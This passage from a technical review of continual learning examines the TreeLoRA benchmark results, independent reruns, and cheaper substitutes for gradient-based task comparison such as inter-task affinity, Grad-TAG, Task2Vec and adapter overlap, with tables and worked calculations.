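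In *CRAFT*, Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026) tested whether the new task's data are enough to predict harm to an old task. Their method freezes the language model and learns small edits to its internal representations, and tasks with similar outputs share an edit. They made pairs of TRACE tasks share an edit and measured how much learning the second task lowered the score on the first. They compared two versions of a distance between the model's outputs, one measured on the new task's data and one on a few stored prompts from the old task.

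In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the distance measured on old prompts had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the damage, while the distance measured on new data had a correlation of −0.24, which is the wrong sign. In a second model, neither distance predicted the damage reliably (0.14 and −0.13). These distances compare outputs, not gradients, so the results are indirect evidence about TreeLoRA, but they suggest that a few stored examples from each old task can be worth keeping.

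### Scores on images and language

For images, Qian and colleagues used a pre-trained vision transformer and split each of three datasets into ten tasks. The closest competitor was HiDeLoRA, which combines shared and task-specific adapters and infers which task an input belongs to.

| Images | HiDeLoRA: accuracy | TreeLoRA: accuracy | HiDeLoRA: time | TreeLoRA: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.46% | 88.54% | 692 s | 214 s |
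| ImageNet-R | 72.28% | 71.94% | 796 s | 260 s |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 73.48% | 73.66% | 194 s | 86 s |

TreeLoRA's implementation includes HiDeLoRA's way of dividing up the problem, and adding the tree and the penalty changed accuracy by between −0.34 and +0.18 points. The CIFAR-100 score stayed between 88.49% and 88.58% as the penalty's strength varied tenfold.

The gain in speed is larger. Qian and colleagues attribute it mainly to updating fewer parameters. That is unlikely to explain a threefold difference, because plain LoRA already updates few parameters and spends most of each step running examples through the frozen network.

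For language models, the score is the average over all tasks, measured after training on the last one. It combines accuracy with measures of summary, code and simplification quality. The first column shows scores for the frozen model with six worked examples in its prompt.

| Benchmark and model | Frozen model | Plain sequential LoRA | HiDeLoRA | O-LoRA | TreeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, Mistral 7B | 45.04 | 46.94 | 51.81 | 52.02 | 54.77 |
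| TRACE, LLaMA 2 7B | 38.94 | 34.30 | 41.60 | 42.78 | 43.52 |
| TRACE, Gemma 2B | 32.30 | 31.89 | 33.25 | 33.73 | 33.41 |
| TRACE, LLaMA 3.2 1B | 31.16 | 29.73 | 33.73 | 32.94 | 36.14 |
| Four classification tasks, order 3 | 48.75 | 49.03 | 61.25 | 63.82 | 62.76 |
| Fifteen classification tasks, order 4 | 52.13 | not reported | 59.44 | 59.89 | 58.45 |

TreeLoRA scored highest in most of the language experiments, including a 15-task extension of TRACE and a test with a 13-billion-parameter model, where it led O-LoRA by 2.8 points. O-LoRA beat it in three cases, all included in the table, and HiDeLoRA beat it on the fifteen-task order. On Gemma, every adapter method was within 1.5 points of the frozen model.

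TreeLoRA's advantage over O-LoRA in limiting forgetting was more consistent on TRACE than on the classification tasks. With Mistral, TreeLoRA lost an average of 3.77 points on earlier TRACE tasks, compared with 8.13 for O-LoRA. With Gemma, it lost 8.50 points, compared with 12.36. On orders 3 and 4 of the classification tasks, it forgot slightly more than O-LoRA.

Qian and colleagues present the tree learned on Mistral as evidence that the method captures how tasks are related. The tree placed C-STANCE, which asks for the stance of Chinese texts, under the same parent as MeetingBank, which asks for summaries of meetings. They explain that both tasks involve understanding discourse, but so do many language tasks. FOMC, which classifies central-bank statements as hawkish or dovish, seems a more natural partner for C-STANCE. In Hossen and colleagues' experiments, C-STANCE and FOMC did share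 parameters, and in one run learning FOMC raised the C-STANCE score from 51 to 56. Those experiments used other models, so the two groupings aren't directly comparable.

### How much the search adds

Qian and colleagues ran the ablation with Mistral 7B on TRACE. They first removed both the penalty and the search, then restored the penalty but chose earlier tasks at random, and finally restored the search.

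| Version | Average final score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no search | 51.92 | 1.3 |
| Penalty, random choice of earlier task | 54.03 | 1.2 |
| Penalty and confidence-bound search | 54.77 | 1.1 |

Choosing the earlier task by gradient difference added 0.74 points, which is less than one standard deviation. With three independent runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.94, so the data are compatible with no benefit. It would take about 20 runs of each version for a gain of this size to reach twice its standard error. The penalty added 2.11 points, about twice its standard error.

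A random choice thus gave about three-quarters of the combined gain. We would expect this if the penalty works mainly by keeping the new adapter near earlier weights, because any earlier task could then supply those weights. The search could still help more with a hundred tasks, since a random choice would rarely find the best one.

Even without the penalty and the search, the system scored 5 points more than plain sequential LoRA, which reached 46.94. This was the largest gain, and the ablation does not isolate its cause. A shorter training schedule may explain part of it, since fewer updates on a new task leave less time to overwrite old ones.

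### Sixteen epochs against forty

Qian and colleagues report that TreeLoRA trains language models about 2.4 times as fast as other advanced methods. According to their appendix, the other LoRA methods trained for a total of 40 epochs across the eight TRACE tasks, while TreeLoRA trained for 16. That is a ratio of 2.5, so the difference in epochs is enough to account for the speedup.

| Model | O-LoRA, 40 epochs | TreeLoRA, 16 epochs | Speedup | O-LoRA per epoch | TreeLoRA per epoch |
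|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1,302 s | 510 s | 2.6 | 32.6 s | 31.9 s |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 1,293 s | 485 s | 2.7 | 32.3 s | 30.3 s |
| Gemma 2B | 592 s | 271 s | 2.2 | 14.8 s | 16.9 s |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 448 s | 179 s | 2.5 | 11.2 s | 11.2 s |

They reply that TreeLoRA can train for less time because it exploits the similarity between tasks, and that other methods get worse on the short schedule. On Gemma 2B, O-LoRA's score fell from 33.73 to 30.60 when they trained it for 16 epochs. That put TreeLoRA 2.8 points ahead at equal training length, on the one language model where O-LoRA had beaten it on TRACE. This result favours TreeLoRA, but it covers only one competitor on one model. They don't report TreeLoRA's score on the 40-epoch schedule, which would show whether its accuracy also depends on stopping early.

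According to the operation counts in the appendix, O-LoRA performs 42 million operations per token on the tenth task and TreeLoRA performs 4.2 million. These figures seem to cover only the adapters. The saving is negligible next to the billions of multiplications in the frozen model, which is consistent with the times per epoch.

Each check in TreeLoRA's search should add a forward and backward pass, so an epoch should take about twice as long as with plain LoRA. On the four models, it took between 7% less and 33% more time. Qian and colleagues mention that in practice they use LoRA adapters to approximate the current task's gradient. If the search compares adapters instead of gradients, it doesn't need the extra pass, and it measures the distance between sets of weights.

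The learning rate is also unclear. The appendix gives 0.0001 for the competing LoRA methods in one paragraph and 0.001 for all methods in another. This difference can greatly affect the score. *Merge before Forget* (2025) reports that plain sequential LoRA on LLaMA 2 7B did best at 0.0001 on a set of classification tasks, but averaged 8.6% over three task orders at 0.001. The baseline's 34.30 on TRACE suggests that Qian and colleagues used the lower rate for it.

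### Reruns and later comparisons

The most informative check so far is by Siddika, Hossen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning*. They used TreeLoRA's own code to run TreeLoRA and three other LoRA methods on the same eight TRACE tasks. They trained each method for three epochs per task and averaged the scores over two random seeds.

| Model | Plain sequential LoRA | O-LoRA | HiDeLoRA | TreeLoRA |
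|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 45.71 | 45.13 | 43.73 | 46.07 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.97 | 40.32 | 38.42 | 39.30 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46.92 | 49.54 | 50.51 | 47.58 |

With equal schedules, TreeLoRA had no consistent advantage, even over plain LoRA. On LLaMA 2 7B, it scored 2.7 points lower than plain LoRA and lost 12.7 points on earlier tasks, compared with 9.7 for plain LoRA. On Qwen3, the frozen model with examples in its prompt scored 46.55, slightly more than any of the four methods.

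The rerun did not replicate the original experiment exactly. Its learning rate was 0.00000965, about a tenth of the lower rate in TreeLoRA's appendix, and TreeLoRA may need a higher rate to benefit from short training. Most of the differences between the four methods are within the noise, since the standard deviations are 1 to 3 points. Siddika and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had little reason to tune TreeLoRA, but they had little reason to tune the plain LoRA baseline either, and TreeLoRA failed to beat it.

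Hossen and colleagues also list TreeLoRA among their baselines. Their TreeLoRA scores match the original ones to the second decimal place, so they are almost certainly copies and don't independently confirm the original results. CRAFT scored 39.45 to TreeLoRA's 36.14 on LLaMA 3.2 1B, but only 43.69 to 43.52 on LLaMA 2 7B. CRAFT trained for 42 epochs and TreeLoRA for 16.

They also point out that TreeLoRA's code calculates forgetting differently from the published formula. The formula averages the drop in score over all tasks, so an improvement on one old task offsets a loss on another. The code counts an improvement as zero, so its forgetting figures can never show that learning a new task helped an old one, which is one of the benefits sharing parameters should bring.

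Siddika and colleagues tested a different gradient rule for sharing in their own method. Each task changes only small blocks of certain weight matrices. Two tasks share a block if the new task's gradient and the old task's update respond to similar input directions, and if a small step along the old update lowers the new task's loss. Like TreeLoRA, the rule does not use the old task's loss.

The agreement was clear only between C-STANCE and FOMC, where fewer than 1% of the blocks that passed had a cosine below 0.02. For later tasks the share was 30% to 53%, and the rule was mostly separating noise. When Siddika and colleagues turned sharing off, the average score rose from 49.16 to 51.70. That comparison used one seed, and two runs of plain LoRA differed by 4.7 points, so it doesn't show that sharing did harm, but it gives no evidence that sharing helped.

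## Cheaper substitutes for comparing gradients

TreeLoRA's bandit search reduces the number of gradient comparisons at each training step. Other methods replace the comparisons with something that needs less computation, memory or old data. Some still start from gradients, while others use trained adapters or short trial runs. Researchers have tested how well these substitutes predict the effect of sharing parameters, some much more carefully than others.

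### Inter-task affinity

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, train all the tasks in one network and measure how a step on one task changes the loss of another. At a given point in training, they update the shared parameters θ with task i's gradient alone, recompute task j's loss on the same batch, and then undo the update. The inter-task affinity of i onto j is

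Z(i→j) = 1 − L_j(θ − ηg_i) / L_j(θ)

The score is positive if the step on task i lowered task j's loss and negative if it raised that loss. The method averages the scores over training and then groups the tasks so that each one trains with partners whose average scores on it are high.

Expanding the loss as in the one-step calculation gives

Z(i→j) ≈ (η g_i · g_j − ½η² g_iᵀ H_j g_i) / L_j

For very small steps, affinity ranks partners by the dot product of their gradients with g_j. With larger steps, it also depends on curvature, which the cosine leaves out. Affinity differs between the two directions because Z(i→j) contains j's loss and curvature, while Z(j→i) contains i's.

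The curvature term matters most for an earlier task that the network has already learned. In the two-parameter example with task A at its minimum, the cosine could not separate the harmful version of the new task from the mild one, but a trial step can, because it raises A's loss ten times as much in the harmful case. Comparing a new task with N earlier ones this way would take one backward pass on the new task and forward passes on stored examples of each earlier task. Fifty and colleagues didn't test this on tasks learned in sequence, and their score divides by L_j, so it would be unstable when an old task's loss is close to zero.

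### When affinity picks the wrong partner

Affinity measures the effect of a partner's step alone, but in joint training that step is added to the task's own step. Fifty and colleagues give an example in which this reverses the ranking of partners. Task a has the loss ½(x² + 10y²), and the parameters are at (−2, −1), where the loss is 7. The gradients of tasks b and c have the same length as a's and point along (8, −2) and (−12, 2). A step on b alone lowers a's loss to 6.96 and a step on c alone lowers it to 6.98, so b has the higher affinity. But a step on a and b together lowers it to 6.09, and a step on a and c together lowers it to 6.07. (These losses correspond to a step size of 0.009, a tenth of the one they state.) Tasks a and b both push y in the same direction, where a's loss curves sharply, so b's step lowers a's loss by less when it is added to a's own step.

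They also state a proposition that is meant to rule out such reversals for convex losses. Suppose the curvature of a's loss lies between α and β in every direction, the step size η is at most 1/β, and the three gradients are equally long. If b has higher affinity onto a than c does, then training a with b lowers a's loss more than training a with c, provided that

cos(g_a, g_c) ≤ (η/4) · αβ/(β − α) − 1

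This condition is restrictive, although Fifty and colleagues call it mild. In their example β is ten times α, so the right-hand side is at most −0.97 and the guarantee applies only if c points almost directly opposite to a. The right-hand side reaches zero only if β is no more than 1.25 times α, and the curvature of real networks varies between directions by far more than that.

The proposition is also false as printed. Let a's loss be ½(x² + 0.9y²), so α = 0.9 and β = 1, and let η = 1. The right-hand side is then 1.25, which no cosine can exceed. Let the parameters be (−0.8, 0.667), so g_a = (−0.8, 0.6), and let g_b = (−0.96, 0.28) and g_c = (−0.28, 0.96). All three gradients have length 1.

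| Step | Task a's loss with b | Task a's loss with c |
|---|---|---|
| Partner alone | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Task a and partner together | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Task b has the higher affinity but is the worse partner. The published proof omits a ‖g_b‖² term after rearranging an inequality. Restoring the term changes the condition to cos(g_a, g_c) ≤ ηβ/2 − 3/2, where the right-hand side is never above −1. The proof then covers only the case where c's gradient points exactly opposite to a's, so the support for inter-task affinity has to come from experiments.

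### Affinity against gradient cosine on CelebA and Taskonomy

Fifty and colleagues compared their method with grouping by gradient cosine on nine attributes from CelebA, a large set of face photographs. They also tried a slower method that trains a network on every pair of tasks and extrapolates to larger groups. To find the best grouping, they trained all 511 combinations of the nine tasks. The table gives the total classification error over the nine attributes, in percentage points. One network shared by all nine tasks had an error of 50.00, and nine separate networks had 49.99.

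| Number of networks | Grouped by gradient cosine | Grouped by affinity | Grouped by pairwise training | Best possible grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.86 | 49.66 | 49.73 | 49.37 |
| 3 | 50.63 | 49.52 | 49.73 | 48.92 |
| 4 | 49.51 | 49.49 | 49.73 | 48.57 |

Affinity did better than the cosine with two, three and four networks, but the difference was clear only with three. It was 1.11 points there, of which 0.77 came from one attribute. With two networks it was 0.20 points, about the standard error of a single attribute's result in that comparison, and with four it was only 0.02. With four networks, affinity achieved about a third of the best grouping's improvement over one shared network, although that improvement is partly due to luck because the best grouping was picked on the test data.

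On Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes with five tasks such as estimating depth and finding edges, grouping tasks by the cosine and by affinity worked equally well. Finding the groups by affinity took 140 fewer GPU hours than by the cosine and 2,008 fewer than by pairwise training. Pairwise training performed worse than affinity with two networks and better with three. Grouping by affinity lowered the test loss by 10.0% compared with one shared network, but by only 1.5% compared with a separate network for each task.

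Fifty and colleagues also tested affinity as a way to choose a single partner for each CelebA attribute. The chosen partners gave about 60% of the accuracy gain over random partners that the best partners would have given. For one attribute, this method chose the worst available partner because all the candidates had nearly the same score. They report a correlation of 0.93 between the gains from the chosen partners and the gains from the best ones, but it falls to about 0.63 without one attribute that had an unusually large gain.

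Three further results bear on gradient comparisons in general:

- Measuring affinity every 10 steps gave groups as good as measuring it at every step, but measuring it every 100 steps lost more than half of the gain over random grouping. Measuring it only in the first quarter of training lost more than a quarter of the gain.
- Computing the loss on held-out images instead of training images hardly changed the scores (a correlation of 0.98) or the quality of the groups. Held-out data may matter more on small datasets, where networks memorise more.
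- The best groups depended on the training settings. The groupings that were best with the learning rate doubled were 1.2% to 3.2% less accurate at the normal learning rate than the groupings that were best there.

### Tracking affinity during training

The trial steps add computation because each one is discarded after its effect is measured. *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization* (Jeong and Yoon, 2025) avoids this waste by measuring the effects of real updates. For each batch, the method updates the network on one group of tasks after another. The forward pass for the next group shows how the last update changed every task's loss, and a running average of these changes gives the "proximal" inter-task affinity. The method then regroups the tasks so that those with positive affinity update together. All the tasks still share one encoder, so the grouping affects the order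 of updates but not which parameters the tasks share.

The score also includes the effect of updating each task's own output module, which makes it less informative for tasks already in the same group. If i and k update together, k's loss reflects k's own progress as well as i's influence. To first order, and ignoring the output modules, the score for i's effect on k turns negative only if g_i · g_k is below −‖g_k‖². Task i can therefore harm k considerably without the algorithm separating them.

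On 11 Taskonomy tasks, a network that updated all tasks at once performed 8.65% worse on average than separate networks. The gap fell to 2.48% when the network updated one task at a time, and to 1.42% when it updated groups of tasks based on affinity. Most of the improvement came from updating tasks in turn. Grouping added about one percentage point, and the one-at-a-time result had a standard deviation of 0.65. Jeong and Yoon report no run with random groups. The affinity-based algorithm used 1.8 groups on average, so it needed far fewer backward passes than methods that compute a gradient for each of the 11 tasks.

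### Grad-TAG: predicting the results of joint training

The most direct way to measure task affinity is to train a model on every pair of tasks and see how well it does on each. With 100 tasks, this takes 4,950 training runs. Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, estimate the results of these runs with a method called Grad-TAG:

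1. Train one base model on all the tasks together.
2. For each training example, compute the gradient of the model's output at the base model's weights. Multiply it by a random matrix that shortens it to 200 numbers.
3. For each combination of tasks, fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the short vectors. Its coefficients convert into an estimate of the weights that fine-tuning on those tasks would produce.
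4. Run the model with the estimated weights on each task and record the score.

An algorithm then clusters the tasks by these scores. To reduce noise, Li and colleagues repeat the procedure with up to nine base models and average the results.

The regression relies on the model's output changing almost linearly as the weights move away from the base model. In tests on a graph network and two language models, the squared error of the linear approximation was at most 3.4% of the squared output when fine-tuning moved the weights by up to 10% of their norm. On two datasets, 94% of the fine-tuned models stayed within that distance. Because the regression linearizes the output and not the loss, it keeps much of the loss's curvature, which a gradient cosine at the same weights would miss.

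Shortening the gradients works because a random projection roughly preserves dot products. Li and colleagues prove that the training loss of the estimated weights is close to the best achievable if the straight-line approximation is accurate and the projected vectors are long enough. The required length grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But the errors in the projected cosines are large compared with the cosines measured in big models. Two perpendicular gradients typically have a cosine of about 1/√d after projection to d numbers, which is 0.07 for 200 numbers and would hide a true cosine of 0.02. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a million numbers per gradient, which is still about a quarter of the 4.2 million parameters in the earlier LoRA example.

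One test of Grad-TAG compared its affinity estimates with results from fully trained models on a graph of YouTube users, where each of 100 tasks is to predict who belongs to one community. With five base models, Grad-TAG took 17.6 GPU hours and 1/45 of the operations needed to train on every pair of tasks. On a graph with 21 million edges, it estimated affinities for 500 tasks in 112 GPU hours, compared with over 8,000 for full training.

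Li and colleagues report an error of 5.7% on the YouTube graph and within 5% on the larger graph, but this measure is lenient. It is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true scores, so an error of 5% means that a typical estimate is off by about 22% of a typical score. A low error also doesn't show that the method ranks partners correctly, because if all the true scores lay between 0.7 and 0.8, guessing 0.75 every time would give an error well below 1%. The better evidence is that networks trained on the resulting groups did about as well as networks grouped by slower methods, and 2.1% better on the YouTube graph than a separate model for each task. In a second experiment, on a language model, the 100 tasks were 100 prompts for the same dataset, so they were much more alike than tasks in continual learning usually are.

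Grad-TAG doesn't suit continual learning as it stands, because the base model trains on every task's data at once. A frozen pre-trained model could replace the base model. The designer would then need to keep only the short vectors, the labels and the model's original outputs, which take about 4 MB for a task with 5,000 examples. But without joint training, fine-tuning might move the weights too far for the approximation to hold, and Li and colleagues didn't test this version.

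### Sketches of gradients with respect to features

Random projections can also summarise a whole dataset. *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients* (Tang, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) uses the output of a chosen layer for each example, called the features, and the gradient of the loss with respect to those features. Both can be computed in ordinary batches with one forward and one backward pass per example, whereas gradients of individual examples with respect to the parameters are slow to compute. The method randomly assigns each example to one of a fixed number of buckets, gives it a random sign, and adds it to the bucket's total, so datasets of different sizes have summaries of equal size.

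One method uses a summary of each network to compute how similar every pair of buckets is in features and in gradients. It multiplies the two similarities to build a table for each network, then compares the tables of two networks. Reversing the sign of every gradient in one network leaves its table unchanged, so the score can't distinguish a task from its opposite.

Tang and colleagues tested the score on 33 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. It ranked networks trained on the same dataset as the most similar, followed by CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, and then CIFAR-10 with the house numbers, which also have ten classes. Comparing features alone did not give this order. But Tang and colleagues had decided in advance that a sensible measure should give this order, and they did not measure whether training on one dataset helped or harmed another.

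### Task2Vec and the squared-gradient accumulator

Task2Vec, a method from 2019, describes a task by how sensitive a network's predictions are to each parameter when the network runs on that task's data. For each parameter it computes

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²

where p(y|x) is the probability that the network assigns to label y for input x. These averages form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Task2Vec then averages them within groups of parameters, such as one weight matrix, so the embedding of a task is a fairly short vector. The designer can keep this vector and discard the data. Comparing a new task with 100 earlier ones then takes 100 cosines between short vectors.

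Squaring the gradients removes their signs, so two opposed tasks can have the same Fisher embedding. Suppose task A has the gradient (3, −1) and task B has (−3, 1). Their gradient cosine is −1, but both have squared gradients of (9, 1), so their embeddings have a similarity of 1. The similarity can never be negative because the squared entries are never negative. The standard definition takes labels from the network's own predictions, so the true labels affect the embedding only through the weights. In Ibrahim's resistor network, the fully reversed task caused the most forgetting, but it used the same inputs as the original task, so the two would have the same Fisher embedding at equal weights.

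A Fisher diagonal contains some information about harm because it shows where the old task is sensitive. Weighting the squares of the new task's update by the old task's Fisher values estimates the curvature term in forgetting, which is also the idea behind EWC. Comparing the two tasks' Fisher diagonals instead measures whether the tasks are sensitive to the same parameters.

*Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Fisher diagonal with a quantity that is already available from training. Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient to scale its steps. This differs from the Fisher diagonal, which squares each example's gradient and then averages, because Adam averages the gradients over a batch and then squares. For two examples with gradients of 3 and −3, the Fisher calculation gives 9 and Adam's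 gives 0. Adam's running average also covers roughly the last thousand steps, so it includes gradients from older weights.

In practice, the accumulator worked about as well as the Fisher diagonal. Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on 22 datasets and used embeddings from each method to predict which dataset would be best to train on before another. Embeddings from the accumulator ranked the best dataset slightly higher on average than those from the Fisher diagonal, and both did better than preferring the largest dataset. Computing the Fisher diagonals took about 14 hours, while loading the accumulators took less than a tenth of a second. In EWC on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, the accumulator reached 75.3% accuracy after rescaling, compared with 76.0% for the Fisher diagonal. Without rescaling, it reached only 61.5%.

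Few of the other substitutes have been tested this way, against real transfer in a sequence of two tasks, but the test covers only the gain on the later task. Losing the signs may matter little for that gain, because the model trains fully on the later task and can reverse whatever doesn't fit. It would matter more for forgetting, because the model doesn't train on the earlier task again and so can't correct the damage.

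### Overlap between trained adapters

A designer who keeps a LoRA adapter for every task could compare the adapters directly, without gradients or old data. Comparing the matrices A and B entry by entry doesn't work because many different pairs give the same update. For example, changing the sign of both matrices leaves the product AB unchanged but gives each matrix a cosine of −1 with its original.

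Comparing the products AB solves this problem, but the products of two adapters trained on the same task can still look unrelated. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* cites evidence that the matrix applied to the input first hardly moves from its random starting values during training. If two adapters train on the same task for one step from different random starts, their updates act on almost unrelated input directions, and the cosine between the two products is about r/d, where r is the rank and d is the layer's width. For rank 8 and a width of 4,096, that is about 0.002.

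The measure in *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* avoids both problems by comparing only the output directions that the adapters can produce. Let U_i be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of task i's product. The similarity of tasks i and j is

‖U_iᵀU_j‖ / √r

which is 1 if the two adapters write to the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular. Two random subspaces of rank 8 in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.04. Comparing one adapter with 100 others in the earlier LLaMA-2-7B example takes about 1.7 billion multiplications, which is less than running one token through the model.

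Like TRGP's projection ratio, this overlap is never negative. An adapter and its exact opposite write to the same subspace, so they score 1. This is harmless in the paper's method, where all tasks share the two large matrices but each has its own small r-by-r matrix between them, which can reverse the sign. If two tasks shared a single adapter without that matrix, they could have an overlap of 1 and either agree perfectly or conflict directly.

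To check the measure, the researchers first trained separate adapters on six simple language tasks. The three closely related pairs, such as counting letters and counting numbers in a list, had high overlap. They then trained one task, removing the even numbers from a list, with several sets of three partner tasks, using only 50 examples per task. The higher the overlap with the partners, the more joint training improved the score. In a wider comparison of task groups, sharing beat separate adapters in most cases, but separate adapters did better when the overlap was very low. Designers need this relation to decide when to share, but the evidence comes from joint training on small language models, and many of the tasks belonged to one family of list and text exercises.

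The designer also has to train an adapter on the new task before measuring its overlap, so the comparison can't make that training unnecessary. But it can show which adapters to merge or discard afterwards.

### Redundant adapters

Dieudonné and colleagues train an on/off switch for each new adapter, which tests whether the adapter is redundant based on performance, without computing a similarity. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the method kept 5 to 8 adapters, depending on task order, and average accuracy was about 0.1 points higher than with all ten. Training the switch takes one extra pass through the new task's data and requires no old data.

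Dieudonné and colleagues also varied the penalty for leaving an adapter on. As the penalty increased on CIFAR-100, the method removed the adapter for task 6 first, then those for tasks 4 and 2, in that order. Except for small deviations at high penalties, adapters removed at one penalty stayed removed at higher ones, so the decisions were not random. The order was noisier on ImageNet-A, but the method removed the adapters for tasks 5 and 8 in 88% of the settings. Accuracy fell when only one or two adapters remained.

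A switch that ends up off doesn't show which earlier adapter made the new one unnecessary, or whether any did, since the pre-trained network and the new output layer might be enough for that task. The switch does respond to sign, because earlier adapters that pushed the outputs the wrong way would raise the new task's loss and keep the switch on. Like the overlap measure, this test comes after the new adapter is trained, so it saves storage but not training compute.

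### Trial transfer in CAT

Another way to find out whether an old task helps a new one is to try it. Ke, Liu and Huang (2021), in *Continual Learning of a Mixed Sequence of Similar and Dissimilar Tasks*, do this in a system called CAT. One network learns all the tasks, and for each task CAT stores a mask that marks the units the task uses. When a new task arrives, the system runs this test for each old task k:

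1. Freeze the network and apply task k's mask, so that it produces the features task k used.
2. Train a single new output layer, called a readout, on these features with the new task's data.
3. Train a fresh network of half the size on the new task alone.
4. Compare the two on held-out data from the new task. If the readout does better, task k counts as similar.

CAT uses one fresh network for all the comparisons. While learning the new task, it blocks changes to the units that dissimilar tasks use. It lets the units of similar tasks change and combines their features through an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each old task.

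Trial transfer uses no old data and measures forward transfer directly. Because the network stays frozen, the system computes each example's features only once per old task. With 100 old tasks and 5,000 training examples, that is 500,000 forward passes, about as much work as running 170,000 examples through both forward and backward passes. The gradient check described earlier, with 900 stored examples from each of 100 old tasks, would run 90,000 examples through both passes. Trial transfer therefore takes more computation than a reliable gradient comparison in this case.

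A weak fresh network also makes nearly every old task look helpful. In a large pre-trained model, features from any old task would usually beat a small network trained from scratch on a few thousand examples, so every old task would count as similar. In that case, it would be fairer to compare against a readout on the pre-trained model without any adapter.

Ke and colleagues measure only the new task's performance when they decide which units to leave open, so trial transfer doesn't test whether the new task will harm the old one. A readout can reverse the sign of a feature, so CAT would count a task and its opposite as similar, and would then let the new task change the old task's units. This might do little harm in CAT, which has a separate output layer for each task, but trial transfer can't show whether it does. CUBER checks the sign of the gradient cosine before it lets a new task change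 old weights.

### Cost, old data, sign and validation

The table compares the substitutes when N tasks have been learned and a designer is about to add another. The sign column shows whether a score can distinguish a task from its opposite.

| Method | Extra computation | What it needs from earlier tasks | Sensitive to sign? | Check against measured transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-task affinity | One backward pass on the new task and forward passes on N old ones, per check | Examples from every task | Yes | Groups for nine face attributes and five vision tasks, trained jointly; equal to or better than gradient cosine |
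| Affinity tracked during training | One forward and one backward pass per group of tasks, at every step | All the data, throughout training | Partly, since a task's own progress can hide harm | Better than plain joint training on three benchmarks, but no comparison with random groups |
| Grad-TAG | Training one or more base models on all tasks, one gradient per example and a small regression per combination | All the data | Yes | Compared with fully trained models for up to 500 tasks, by a lenient error measure; groups also tested |
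| Sketches of feature gradients | One forward and one backward pass per example | A fixed-size summary | No | None; only the expected order of three image datasets |
| Task2Vec | One gradient per example of the new task | One short vector per task | No | Choosing the best earlier dataset among 22; gain on the later task only |
| Squared-gradient accumulator | Almost none | The saved accumulator or a short vector made from it | No | The same test as Task2Vec, with slightly better results |
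| Overlap of trained adapters | Training the new adapter, then small matrix products | The old adapters | No | Gains from joint training rose with overlap in small language models |
| On/off switch for a new adapter | Training the new adapter, then one more pass through the data | The old adapters | Yes, for the effect on the new task | Accuracy held up after removing adapters on three image benchmarks |
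| Trial transfer (CAT) | N readouts and one small fresh network | The network and a mask for each task | No, because the readout can reverse signs | Measures the gain on the new task directly, but not harm to old ones |
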